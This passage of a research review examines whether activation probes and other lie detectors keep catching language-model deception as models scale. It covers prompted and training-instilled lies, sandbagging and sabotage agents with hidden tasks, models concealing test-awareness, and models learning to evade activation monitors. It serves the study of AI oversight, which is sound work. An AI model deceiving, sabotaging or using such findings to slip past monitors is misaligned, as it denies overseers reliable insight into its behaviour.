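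Al Zami and colleagues tested a direction that can be computed without labelled lies. They averaged a model's activations while it played deceptive characters and subtracted the average for honest characters. In three of the four models, this direction transferred better at the middle layer than probes trained on a single dataset. It failed on Qwen2.5-72B, the largest model.

Even a good score on the denials can be misleading, because 125 of Llama's 139 lies in that dataset are denials of knowledge. Checking whether a response denies knowledge therefore gives an AUROC of 0.916 without any activations. To control for this, Al Zami and colleagues compared 78 lies with 112 honest responses, where both groups consisted only of the sentence "I do not know the answer." None of their persona directions did better on this comparison for Llama than random directions could.

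They then built a second direction from questions the model could answer and questions nobody can answer, each followed by the same scripted denial of knowing the answer. This direction separated lies from identical honest denials in two of the four models, narrowly in a third, and not in the fourth. So it is sometimes possible to detect that a model knows an answer it denies knowing, but with only four models, each from a different family, we can't tell whether size affects this.

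*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* examines which parts of a probe transfer to new data. It splits activations into principal components and uses a language model to judge whether each component captures deception generally, based on the examples that activate it most and least. Probes limited to the highest-scoring components closed 78 percent of the gap to the best possible selection on insider trading, but only 25 percent on sandbagging. The components that ordinary probes weighted most heavily seemed to encode surface features of the training set.

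Fine-tuned lie detectors have the same difficulty. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie in the training data. On other types it stayed between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking a model without this training, and combining more datasets did not help. Asking models without fine-tuning them worked better with larger models, though not at every step up in size. AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B, 0.46 to 0.80 for Gemma-3-27B, and near chance for smaller models.

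### New styles

Changing the style of a response is a milder test, because the kind of lie stays the same. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, ran this test on Gemma 3 models with 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Kumar trained the probes on factual questions, with a system prompt asking for either an honest or a false answer. On new questions in the same neutral style, probes on the last token scored at least 0.998 at every size, so there was no trend with size.

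Kumar then had the models answer in eight other styles, such as pirate talk, Shakespearean English and sarcasm. The mean AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4B model and to 0.485, no better than guessing, for the 27B model. When Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested on the other four, the scores were 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. Both models contained the information, so the earlier decline came from training on a single style and does not show that deception becomes harder to read as models grow.

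It may seem strange that narrow training data should hurt more in a larger model. The algebra used for negation shows how this can happen, with a direction θ_d for deception and a direction θ_x for some feature of neutral text that happens to accompany deception in the training data:

h = c + d·θ_d + x·θ_x + noise

Here d is 1 for deceptive responses and −1 for honest ones. In the training data x always equals d, so a mass-mean probe learns θ_d + θ_x. If a new style makes x vary at random between 1 and −1, and the two directions are perpendicular, the probe's score becomes, apart from a constant and noise,

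d·‖θ_d‖² + x·‖θ_x‖²

In an invented example, the squared lengths of the deception direction and the x direction are 2 and 1 in a small model, and 3 and 4 in a large one. In the small model, every deceptive response scores above every honest one. In the large model, a deceptive response with x = −1 scores −1, while an honest response with x = 1 scores 1. The probe therefore ranks a quarter of deceptive–honest pairs wrongly, and AUROC drops to 0.75, even though the deception direction is longer than in the small model. Training on several styles removes the correlation between x and d, so the probe learns θ_d alone and ranks every pair correctly in both models.

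Kumar's result is encouraging for probes, but it has limits. Varied training covered only the 4B and 27B models. Between 29 and 41 percent of the answers labeled "deceptive" may not have been deceptive, since the models sometimes answered correctly despite the instruction to lie. This possible mislabeling hardly affected the scores, which suggests that the probes detected the instruction to lie more than any false statement. Varied styles also do not solve the problem of new kinds of lies. Probes on the 12B and 27B models transferred poorly between Kumar's datasets even after a change of layer, so a badly chosen layer was not the cause.

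The number of directions a probe can use affects its score. Kumar's probes scored between 0.61 and 0.80 when limited to the first principal component, but above 0.90 in all four models with five components. Boxo and colleagues also found many directions that carry information about deception, from about 20 in a 3B Qwen model to nearly 100 in a 14B one. A larger model may therefore give a probe more ways to succeed on its training data, and only some of these will work on other data.

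### Choosing a threshold in advance

AUROC compares scores within one dataset. Using a probe on new data requires a threshold fixed in advance, usually by allowing a small share of false alarms on ordinary responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe detected at least 96 percent of deceptive responses with false alarms on 1 percent of ordinary ones. Cooney, together with David Africa and Geoffrey Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, later reproduced the experiment and found an error in the released code. Correcting it lowered the detection rate on the role-play data from 96 to 73.2 percent.

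The probe scores a response by averaging its token scores, so the threshold should be the value that 1 percent of these averages exceed. The code instead pooled the token scores from all responses and took the value that 1 percent of them exceed, which gives long responses more influence than short ones. In an invented example, 980 responses have 100 tokens each, none scoring above 1, and another 20 responses have two tokens each, all scoring 5. Only 40 of the 98,040 tokens score above 1, so the pooled threshold is at most 1 and flags all 20 short responses. That is 2 percent of responses instead of the intended 1 percent. A threshold that is too low also catches more lies.

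The correction does not change the AUROC of 0.964, because AUROC does not depend on a threshold. Probes with a good AUROC often have a disappointing detection rate. In *AgentDecept* (2026), which tests agents that use tools, a linear probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8 percent of the deceptive runs when the threshold allowed false alarms on 2 percent of neutral turns, and 18.9 percent when the threshold allowed them on 1 percent. At a strict threshold, the detection rate depends on the few honest examples with the highest scores, which hardly affect AUROC.

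A new dataset makes this worse. Hollinsworth and colleagues chose thresholds that caught 90 percent of the deceptive DolusChat responses, then measured the share of honest responses the probe also flagged. A probe trained on DolusChat flagged 0.3 percent of honest responses for Llama-70B and 1.9 percent for Qwen-32B. Probes trained on two other datasets flagged 3.7 and 14 percent for Llama, and between 43 and 67 percent for Qwen. These results show that a finding from one large model may not hold for another, but they do not show that larger models have more stable thresholds, because the two models differ in family as well as size.

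### Thirty-one models that lie on request

The broadest evidence on size comes from *"Did you lie?"*, in which Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. They used trivia questions with 64 system prompts that call for honesty and 64 that lead the model to lie, through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so larger models could not score better just by knowing more answers, although their question sets probably included harder questions.

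Two of the detectors, the Apollo probe and the did-you-lie probe, are probes on a single layer. The did-you-lie probe reads the model's answer to a follow-up question about lying. The third looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions. The fourth is a judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and answer but not the system prompt. The search for the best settings allowed small neural networks as well as linear probes, so the results are only an approximate measure of linear readability.

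The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. Capability here means a model's score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, and a larger model can score lower. Qwen3-32B has more parameters than Qwen3.5-27B, but it scores 16 on the index while Qwen3.5-27B scores 42. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.74 on Qwen3-32B and 0.95 on Qwen3.5-27B.

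Within a family, the trend depends on the probe.

| Family | Parameters, in billions | Apollo probe | Did-you-lie probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 12, 27 | 0.74, 0.81 | 0.72, 0.78 |
| Gemma 4 | 2, 4, 26, 31 | 0.79, 0.83, 0.91, 0.95 | 0.76, 0.82, 0.77, 0.68 |
| Qwen3 | 4, 8, 14, 30, 32 | 0.64, 0.74, 0.87, 0.86, 0.74 | 0.68, 0.69, 0.80, 0.82, 0.76 |
| Qwen3.5 | 4, 27, 35, 122 | 0.89, 0.95, 0.88, 0.86 | 0.82, 0.93, 0.88, 0.92 |
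| GPT-OSS | 20, 120 | 0.75, 0.80 | 0.74, 0.72 |

In Gemma 4, one probe improves steadily as model size increases, while the other scores lower on the largest model than on the smallest. In Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, the Apollo probe scores highest in the middle of the size range. Some of these models use only part of their parameters for each token, which makes their sizes harder to compare, but that cannot explain why two probes show different trends on the same models.

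Across all 31 models in the published scores, the rank correlation between probe score and capability is about 0.52 for the Apollo probe and 0.54 for the did-you-lie probe. Among the 15 models that score 36 or more on the capability index, it is only 0.05 and 0.07. Probe scores for these 15 models are higher on average than for the weaker 16, by about 0.07 for each probe, but they don't visibly improve with capability within the group. The strongest model, Kimi K2.6, gets 0.84 and 0.73. This doesn't prove that the trend has stopped, because 15 models are few and restricting the range of capability usually lowers the correlation. But extrapolating the trend to stronger models would rely mostly on differences among weak ones.

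Part of the judge's upward trend has a different cause, which is that only some models write out reasoning for it to read. Its balanced accuracy was between 0.53 and 0.60 on Llama-3.3-70B and the two Gemma 3 models, which do not write out their reasoning, and at least 0.74 on all the other models with an index score.

Detectors that use only a model's ordinary output can become less accurate as models grow. In *Seamless Deception*, Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026) trained classifiers to detect from a model's short stories whether it was concealing knowledge of an unrelated topic. When models were prompted to conceal the knowledge, the classifiers did no better than chance on any model above 70 billion parameters.

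### Lies instilled by training

In the 31-model comparison, a prompt elicited every lie. A model that had acquired a hidden goal in training would lie without being prompted to. Researchers imitate this with model organisms, but a model trained to say false things is not necessarily lying. If training makes a model say that the sky is green, the model might still believe the sky is blue, might now believe it is green, or might have learned the sentence as a reflex.

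Some evidence suggests that training can change the belief itself. *When role playing do models believe what they say* found that training a model to speak as a historical character did not change its internal truth representation, while other kinds of training moved some of the character's false beliefs towards the "true" side of a truth probe. For one of these kinds, the shift was clearer in the larger model. A truth probe that classifies such a statement as true is reading the model correctly, although a benchmark would count the result as a missed lie.

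Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that these models hold the beliefs they are supposed to lie about. Labels in prompted datasets can also be unreliable. In one part of Liars' Bench, an independent model disagreed with the answer marked as correct in 34 percent of the supposed lies and 13 percent of the honest responses. Wrong labels lower a probe's score even when it reads the model's beliefs perfectly.

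They therefore trained 13 organisms of their own from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B. One kind invents citations about AI safety, another does badly on maths questions in English, and another assumes that the user is a woman. All deny their behaviour when asked. To check that the beliefs were real, they first looked at the reasoning each model writes before it answers and kept only cases where the belief clearly appeared in it. For example, the organism that assumes the user is a woman reasons that it knows the user's gender and should deny knowing it, and then does so.

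This could still be a learned script, so they also tested some of the organisms on tasks unlike those in training. One task was to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, where the verb and adjective have to agree with the speaker's gender. On tasks of this kind, the Qwen3.5 organisms used the gender they had been trained to assume 60 percent of the time on average, and the Qwen3.6 organisms 78 percent. On 94 percent of new problems, the maths organisms reasoned about underperforming.

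All three detectors that do not read the reasoning did much worse on these organisms than on prompted lies. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

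The drop may be larger than it looks, because the Apollo probe scored 0.95 and 0.84 on prompted lies by the two original Qwen models, and the did-you-lie probe scored 0.93 and 0.88 on the same lies.

The judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the organisms, but the test favoured it. The researchers established what each model believed by reading its reasoning, which is itself a way of detecting lies, and they discarded the cases where the reasoning didn't reveal the belief. The judge then read the same reasoning. The test therefore excluded lies that leave no trace in the reasoning, which are the ones a probe would be most useful for.

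The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 was close to chance, but its AUROC of 0.75 was as high as the did-you-lie probe's. Much of the drop in balanced accuracy could therefore be due to the choice of threshold. If the scores of lies and honest answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 puts their averages 0.95 standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags 1 percent of honest answers would then catch only 9 percent of lies, for a balanced accuracy of 0.54, while a threshold halfway between the averages would give 0.68. Changing the threshold would not reverse the fall in AUROC from 0.91 to 0.75.

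That fall could come from the training or from the different kind of lie the organisms tell. To separate the two, Cooney and colleagues used a prompt to make an untrained Qwen3.5-27B behave like the organisms with a secret about gender. The Apollo probe had an AUROC of only 0.68 on this model, so it had trouble with this kind of lie even without the training. The did-you-lie probe scored between 0.90 and 0.93, so its loss on the trained version seems to come from the training. This comparison covers one behaviour in one model. On a similar organism in Liars' Bench, Al Zami and colleagues' direction for knowledge beat random directions by a few hundredths in Llama-3.3-70B and did not beat them in Mistral-Small-24B.

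Lies may also arise without any prompt or deliberate training. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* splits test responses by whether the model received an added instruction to deceive. The probe separated instructed deception from truthful responses almost perfectly but barely detected deception that arose without such an instruction. This held for both the 8B and the 70B model, even when the probe was trained on the models' own responses.

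The negative results on trained lying may still be due more to the probes than to the models. *Telling FIBS* tests hidden goals again with far more training data (163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds) and a probe that combines six layers and many tokens. One test uses two model organisms that deny having the same goal, which only one of them has, so the same denial is a lie in one case and honest in the other. The probe told the two apart with an AUROC of 0.995 when the reasoning was removed, and it caught 94 percent of the lies while wrongly flagging 3 percent of the honest denials.

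This shows that the activations contain the information, but because the probe is a small transformer, it doesn't show that the information is linearly accessible. The two organisms also had different training, so the probe might respond to a goal that appeared often in a model's training, whether or not the model believes it has that goal. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that trained lies can't be detected from a model's activations.

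### Which trends survive

Probes improve with model size when their training data cover the kind of lie being tested, but the improvement shrinks or disappears as the training data become less similar to the test. Nobody has yet measured a trend with size for trained lying. Both base models of the belief-verified organisms have 27 billion parameters, and the Liars' Bench organisms come from different model families.

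| Test | Models compared | Change with size |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of lie as in training | Llama, 1B to 8B | AUROC rises from 0.863 to 0.936 |
| Prompted lies with varied motives | 31 models, 2B to 1T | Balanced accuracy rises with capability, with little change among the strongest models |
| A different kind of lie | Five models, 1B to 9B | No improvement, and an average AUROC near chance |
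| New styles, neutral training data | Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | AUROC falls from 0.759 to 0.485 |
| New styles, varied training data | Gemma 3, 4B and 27B | Almost none, with AUROC near 0.98 at both sizes |
| Deception without an instruction | Llama, 8B and 70B | No clear improvement, with weak detection at both sizes |
| Lies instilled by training | Two 27B models | Unknown |

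## Deciding what to rely on in future systems

The recipe for a probe (the training data, token, relative depth and fitting method) and some idea of how well it will work may carry over to a model larger than those in the experiments. The probe's weights do not carry over to a separately trained model, because the hundredth entry of one model's activations has no connection with the hundredth entry of another's.

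### What to measure again

The best relative depth doesn't change reliably with model size, so each new model needs its own layer sweep. *Telling FIBS*, which tests probes for lies and sabotage on nine models, avoids depending on a single layer by probing six layers in every model, spaced evenly between relative depths of 0.3 and 0.9. The linear version trains one probe per layer and averages those that fit the training data reasonably well.

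The probe's threshold has to come from honest messages that the new model wrote itself, in the setting where the probe will run. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, a probe trained on text from other models flagged more than half of an 8B model's own truthful responses at thresholds meant to catch nearly all lies.

Transfer also needs a new test on each model, with whole kinds of lie left out of the probe's training data. The trend on one kind of lie is a poor guide to even the direction of the trend on another.

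Probes will probably work at least as well on a larger model as on a smaller one in the same family when the lies are similar to those in the training data. Fitting a curve to the probe errors of several model sizes can make this forecast more precise, but only for the same kind of data. One can check the curve by fitting it without the largest available model and predicting that model's score. If the prediction is off by 0.05, a forecast for a model ten times larger should have a margin of error of at least 0.05.

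The smallest models are poor stand-ins for large ones. In *Telling FIBS*, every probe did far worse on the smallest model of each family. Changing a follow-up question shifted AUROC by up to 0.33 on Qwen3.5-2B, but by at most 0.06 on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more. A pilot study on a 2B model could therefore lead researchers to reject a method that would work well on a large one.

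### When lies are rare

A probe with good test scores can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose that a model sends a million messages, 100 of which are lies, and that a probe catches 73 percent of the lies and wrongly flags 1 percent of the honest messages. These are about the corrected figures for the Apollo probe on role-play. The probe then raises 73 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 138 is a lie. In general,

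share of alarms that are lies = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F)

where π is the share of messages that are lies, D is the detection rate and F is the false-alarm rate. Catching all 100 lies would raise the share only from 0.7 to 1 percent. For half the alarms to be real at the original detection rate, the probe could flag only one honest message in about 13,700.

A small gain in AUROC barely changes this. The table assumes that the scores for lies and for honest messages follow bell curves of equal width.

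| AUROC | Lies caught, with 10,000 false alarms | False alarms, with 73 lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 50 | 43,300 |
| 0.97 | 63 | 20,300 |
| 0.99 | 83 | 3,710 |
| 0.999 | 98 | 86 |

Raising AUROC from 0.95 to 0.97 would be a respectable gain from a larger model, but the probe would still raise hundreds of false alarms for every lie it caught. An AUROC of 0.999 would be enough if the scores followed bell curves far into their tails, but that assumption is risky and takes a lot of data to test. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the false-alarm rate is below one in 13,700 would take about 41,000 honest messages without a single false alarm.

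False alarms are a bigger problem for agents because they take many steps. If errors at different steps were independent, a probe that flags 1 percent of honest steps would raise at least one false alarm in 63 percent of honest 100-step runs.

A probe is therefore more useful as a first filter. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system that starts with activation probes, followed by a model that reviews what happened, further automated investigation, and then human review. In the example, suppose a reviewer confirms 90 percent of the true alarms and 1 percent of the false ones. That leaves 66 true alarms and 100 false ones, which people could check. But if a lie is visible only in the activations, a reviewer that reads the text has no evidence of it and may dismiss the alarms that matter most.

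False alarms also matter for monitors that do not use probes. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's AI model Claude assess the safety of each conversation right after responding. With false alarms on 1 percent of conversations, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones. The method improves as models become more capable, and it takes little extra computation because the model has already processed the conversation. However, it is meant to catch misuse by users, and a model that lies to a user might also lie in its assessment.

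### Lie detectors in training

Developers can also use a probe during training to avoid rewarding lies. In preference learning, labellers choose the better of two responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. If a labeller prefers a response because they believe a lie in it, they teach the model to lie. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, by researchers at the safety organisation FAR.AI, tests using a linear probe to send suspicious responses to a more expensive labeller who can recognise lies.

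The researchers simulated the labellers by giving an undetected lie a reward of 2, a truthful response 1, and a detected lie −1. The simulated labellers prefer one response to another with probability σ(R₁ − R₂), where R₁ and R₂ are the two responses' rewards. They therefore prefer an undetected lie to the truth 73 percent of the time, but a detected lie only 12 percent. Every lie that the probe misses pushes the model towards lying. An earlier study of the method, *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), found that models lied more when the detection rate was lower.

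*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* reports that undetected lies fell from 34 percent of responses with the 1B Llama model to 14 percent with the 405B model. Better probes are unlikely to be the main reason, since AUROCs were above 0.98 at every size. Two other factors predicted the result about equally well in most experiments: how strongly the reward model favoured undetected lies, and how often the language model already told them before reinforcement learning. Larger models told fewer beforehand, and the researchers think they also learned more efficiently from the same training. The decline was statistically robust only at detection rates of 80 percent or more.

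The remaining 14 percent also suggests that a threshold can miss far more lies than intended. The researchers tested the trained models with a threshold that should miss only 0.1 percent of lies. Yet undetected lies made up 14 percent of all the 405B model's responses, so the probe must have missed at least 14 percent of that model's lies. Refitting the probe on the trained models' activations made no difference, so outdated weights don't explain the misses. Training may have favoured lies that the probe misses, or the models' own lies may differ from those in the probe's training data. Some of the responses counted as lies may also have been honest, because another language model judged which ones were deceptive.

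One response shows how a probe can miss a lie. A Llama-3.3-70B model, trained with a detection rate of 80 percent, had information that an activist's personal data had leaked. When the activist asked how preparations for a protest were going, the model talked about police patrols and counterprotesters but did not mention the leak. The probe gave this evasion a lower deception score than a truthful response to the same question.

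The researchers also tried rejecting every flagged response without sending it to the expensive labeller. Undetected deception was about the same, at roughly 10 to 20 percent for detection rates of at least 90 percent. Rejecting flagged responses outright saves money when false alarms are rare, but it also penalises honesty if the probe often flags honest responses. The researchers advise developers to improve the probe's training data before relying on scale, and to match those data to the responses used in training. Such data can be expensive when lies are rare, because most of the expensive labels are then used to find enough lies to train the probe, according to calculations in the 2025 study.

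### Probes for sabotage

*Telling FIBS*, published in October 2026, provides the best evidence that probes can monitor large agents as they work. The researchers gave each agent an ordinary task and, in some runs, also a hidden task that the user had not requested. After every action, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

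The best probes reached an AUROC of 0.987 on the SHADE-Arena tasks and 0.980 on the BashArena tasks, compared with 0.977 and 0.976 for the strongest monitors that read only the text of the agent's actions. The gap was wider when the threshold allowed false alarms on 1 percent of steps. For Qwen3.5-397B, one probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, a large language model that read the transcript. These thresholds came from the test data, so detection rates in actual use could be lower.

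The agents had instructions to carry out the hidden task, so the results do not show that probes would catch sabotage an agent chose by itself. But a probe could not do well just by recognising the instruction, because the test counted steps taken before the sabotage began as honest, even though the instruction was already there.

Linear probes may not be enough for the strongest models. On most of the larger models, averaging linear probes over layers scored within 0.05 of the more complex methods. On Kimi K3, it scored 0.89, compared with 0.98 for the two methods that combine information across many tokens and layers. This is only one model, but the gap is a reason to test the more complex methods alongside linear probes. The probes kept improving with more training data, up to the full set of about 153,000 examples, so collecting varied examples may help more than waiting for a model whose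 beliefs are easier to read.

Another experiment shows that an audit can miss a lie even when the probe works. The researchers trained a model to steer enterprise customers, but not free-tier customers, towards a fictional cloud company and to deny doing so. A probe that wrongly flagged 2 percent of honest answers caught 94 percent of the denials to enterprise customers but only 2 percent of those to free-tier customers. The researchers suggest that the character the model plays for free-tier customers does not believe it has the goal. To find such a lie, an auditor would have to probe the model in the situation where it pursues the goal.

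### Models that reason at length

There is much less evidence about models that reason before they answer. Only 5.5 percent of the training examples in *Telling FIBS* contain reasoning, and the main tests removed most of the reasoning. In a test of whether Nemotron-3 and Kimi K3 had changed their answers because of a hint, detection improved when the reasoning was left in. The study of lie detectors in training did not include reasoning models.

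When a model reasons over thousands of tokens, a probe may read the wrong token. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests which activations contain enough information to solve a task by copying them, one at a time, from a run with written reasoning into a run where the model answers directly. On average, 17 percent of these activations recovered the answer in Llama-3.1-8B and 28 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. The others may lack the answer or hold it in a form that the direct run cannot use.

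Representations can also change during reasoning. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave the reasoning model QwQ-32B 15 versions of block-stacking puzzles, each replacing words such as "pick up" with different unrelated words such as "attack". Over about the first 7,000 tokens of reasoning, the representations of the same action became more alike across versions, so they depended less on the word and more on what the action does. Inserting representations from late in the reasoning into an early point raised accuracy from 33 to as much as 43 percent, which is evidence that the model uses them.

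This change supports the idea that models build abstract representations that a probe could read, but it weakens a probe fitted too early. If a direction turns by 60 degrees during the reasoning, a probe along the original direction picks up only half the signal. Kharlapenko and colleagues studied actions in puzzles, not truth, so truth directions may not turn as much. They also saw nearly the same change when QwQ's base model read the same text, which suggests that it comes from the long context rather than from training the model to reason.

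Models that reason in activations without writing text are a harder case. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) trains linear probes to detect when such a model is in a state of misaligned reasoning, even though its output looks normal. Transfer accuracy fell from 89.4 percent at the first of six reasoning steps to 58.3 percent, close to chance, at the last. A probe applied only at the end of the reasoning would miss most of what was detectable at the start.

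Reading many tokens can help. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) predicts a model's final output from its activations across the prompt and the reasoning. The method keeps each layer's strongest signals across all tokens, then combines the predictions of several layers. It did at least as well as single-layer probes. But its probes are nonlinear, so this result does not show that the information is linearly accessible.

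A model's written reasoning is also useful evidence, but it does not always reveal what the model will do. In *Think Before You Lie* (2026), language models read parts of another model's reasoning and predicted whether it would recommend honesty or deception. Their predictions about a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were right in 95 percent of the cases that ended in honesty and 70 percent of those that ended in deception. Some of this gap could come from a tendency to predict honesty when in doubt.

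For a reasoning model, it is sensible to fit and test probes at several points, including the beginning and end of the reasoning and the final answer, because a probe that works well at the final answer may not work during the reasoning.

### Will beliefs become easier or harder to read?

Beliefs may well become easier to read as models grow. Larger LLaMA-2 models separated truth from surface features more clearly, and wider activations leave more room between features. *Telling FIBS* found that nearly every probe improved with size in both the Qwen3.5 and Nemotron-3 families. It concludes that probes will probably stay effective on future models, partly because they do not depend on written reasoning.

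The reasons for pessimism are mostly not about how clearly a single activation represents truth. A model could represent truth clearly at the end of a statement and still make its decisions over hundreds of earlier steps. So the arguments for optimism and pessimism can both be right, and we can't tell from a trend measured on short statements which matters more for an agent.

Beliefs that people cannot label are another difficulty. A future model might correctly represent a widely accepted scientific result as false. A probe trained on what people consider true could learn a direction for truth or one for what experts accept, since both fit every label. One partial test is to train the probe on labels that non-experts can check and then test it on questions that only experts can answer. The best probes on the "quirky" models did fairly well in a similar test, when trained on easy questions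 and tested on hard ones. But no such test can cover questions that nobody can answer.

Training can also make a probe less reliable. A model rewarded for keeping the probe's score low can become more honest, or it can keep lying in ways the probe misses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* cites a 2025 experiment by Gupta and Jenner in which models learned to evade monitors of their activations when training directly rewarded evasion. It also cites later work by Taufeeque and colleagues, who found that limiting how far training can change the model's behaviour may prevent this. To lower the risk, the FAR.AI researchers used their probe only to label data, not as a direct reward. They still reported 14 percent undetected lies, which suggests that indirect pressure may also lead to evasion.

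A forecast based on model size alone leaves out how much developers train the model against a probe and whether they have it write out its reasoning. Developers can better judge whether a model's beliefs are still readable by keeping a probe out of training and testing it on a separate set of lies that nobody uses to improve the model.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can detect only what it was trained to detect, but tools that translate activations into text can reveal things nobody thought to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe an activation in text and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Both copies are rewarded for accurate reconstruction, so training needs no labels for truth or deception.

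Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model seemed to believe it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers checked these cases with other methods, which is necessary because the training rewards reconstruction rather than true descriptions. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, points out that the descriptions can contain false claims and depend on the layer. Choosing a layer therefore remains a problem even without a probe.

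Another tool, the J++ lens, is closer to a linear probe. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe it as a single linear map for each layer that reads out the concepts the model is using. Like the linear functions for recalled facts, it comes from Jacobians, but it discards groups of activations that give noisy results. In preliminary tests, it found the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning better than earlier versions did. A linear map can therefore read at least some of these steps, even when the model does not write them down.

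The need for such tools is growing. Lindsey reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. The UK's AI Security Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could get worse as AI develops. According to Lindsey, monitors that read activations can already help catch problems that other monitors miss, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

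Text tools and probes work best together. If descriptions of a new model's activations repeatedly mention hiding a mistake from the user, researchers can write minimal pairs in which the model either hides or admits the same mistake, and train a probe on them. They can use the probe to check whether the description was right about those examples, and it takes little enough compute to run on every message. They can also measure the false-alarm rate of the probe's score, which they can't do with a written description.
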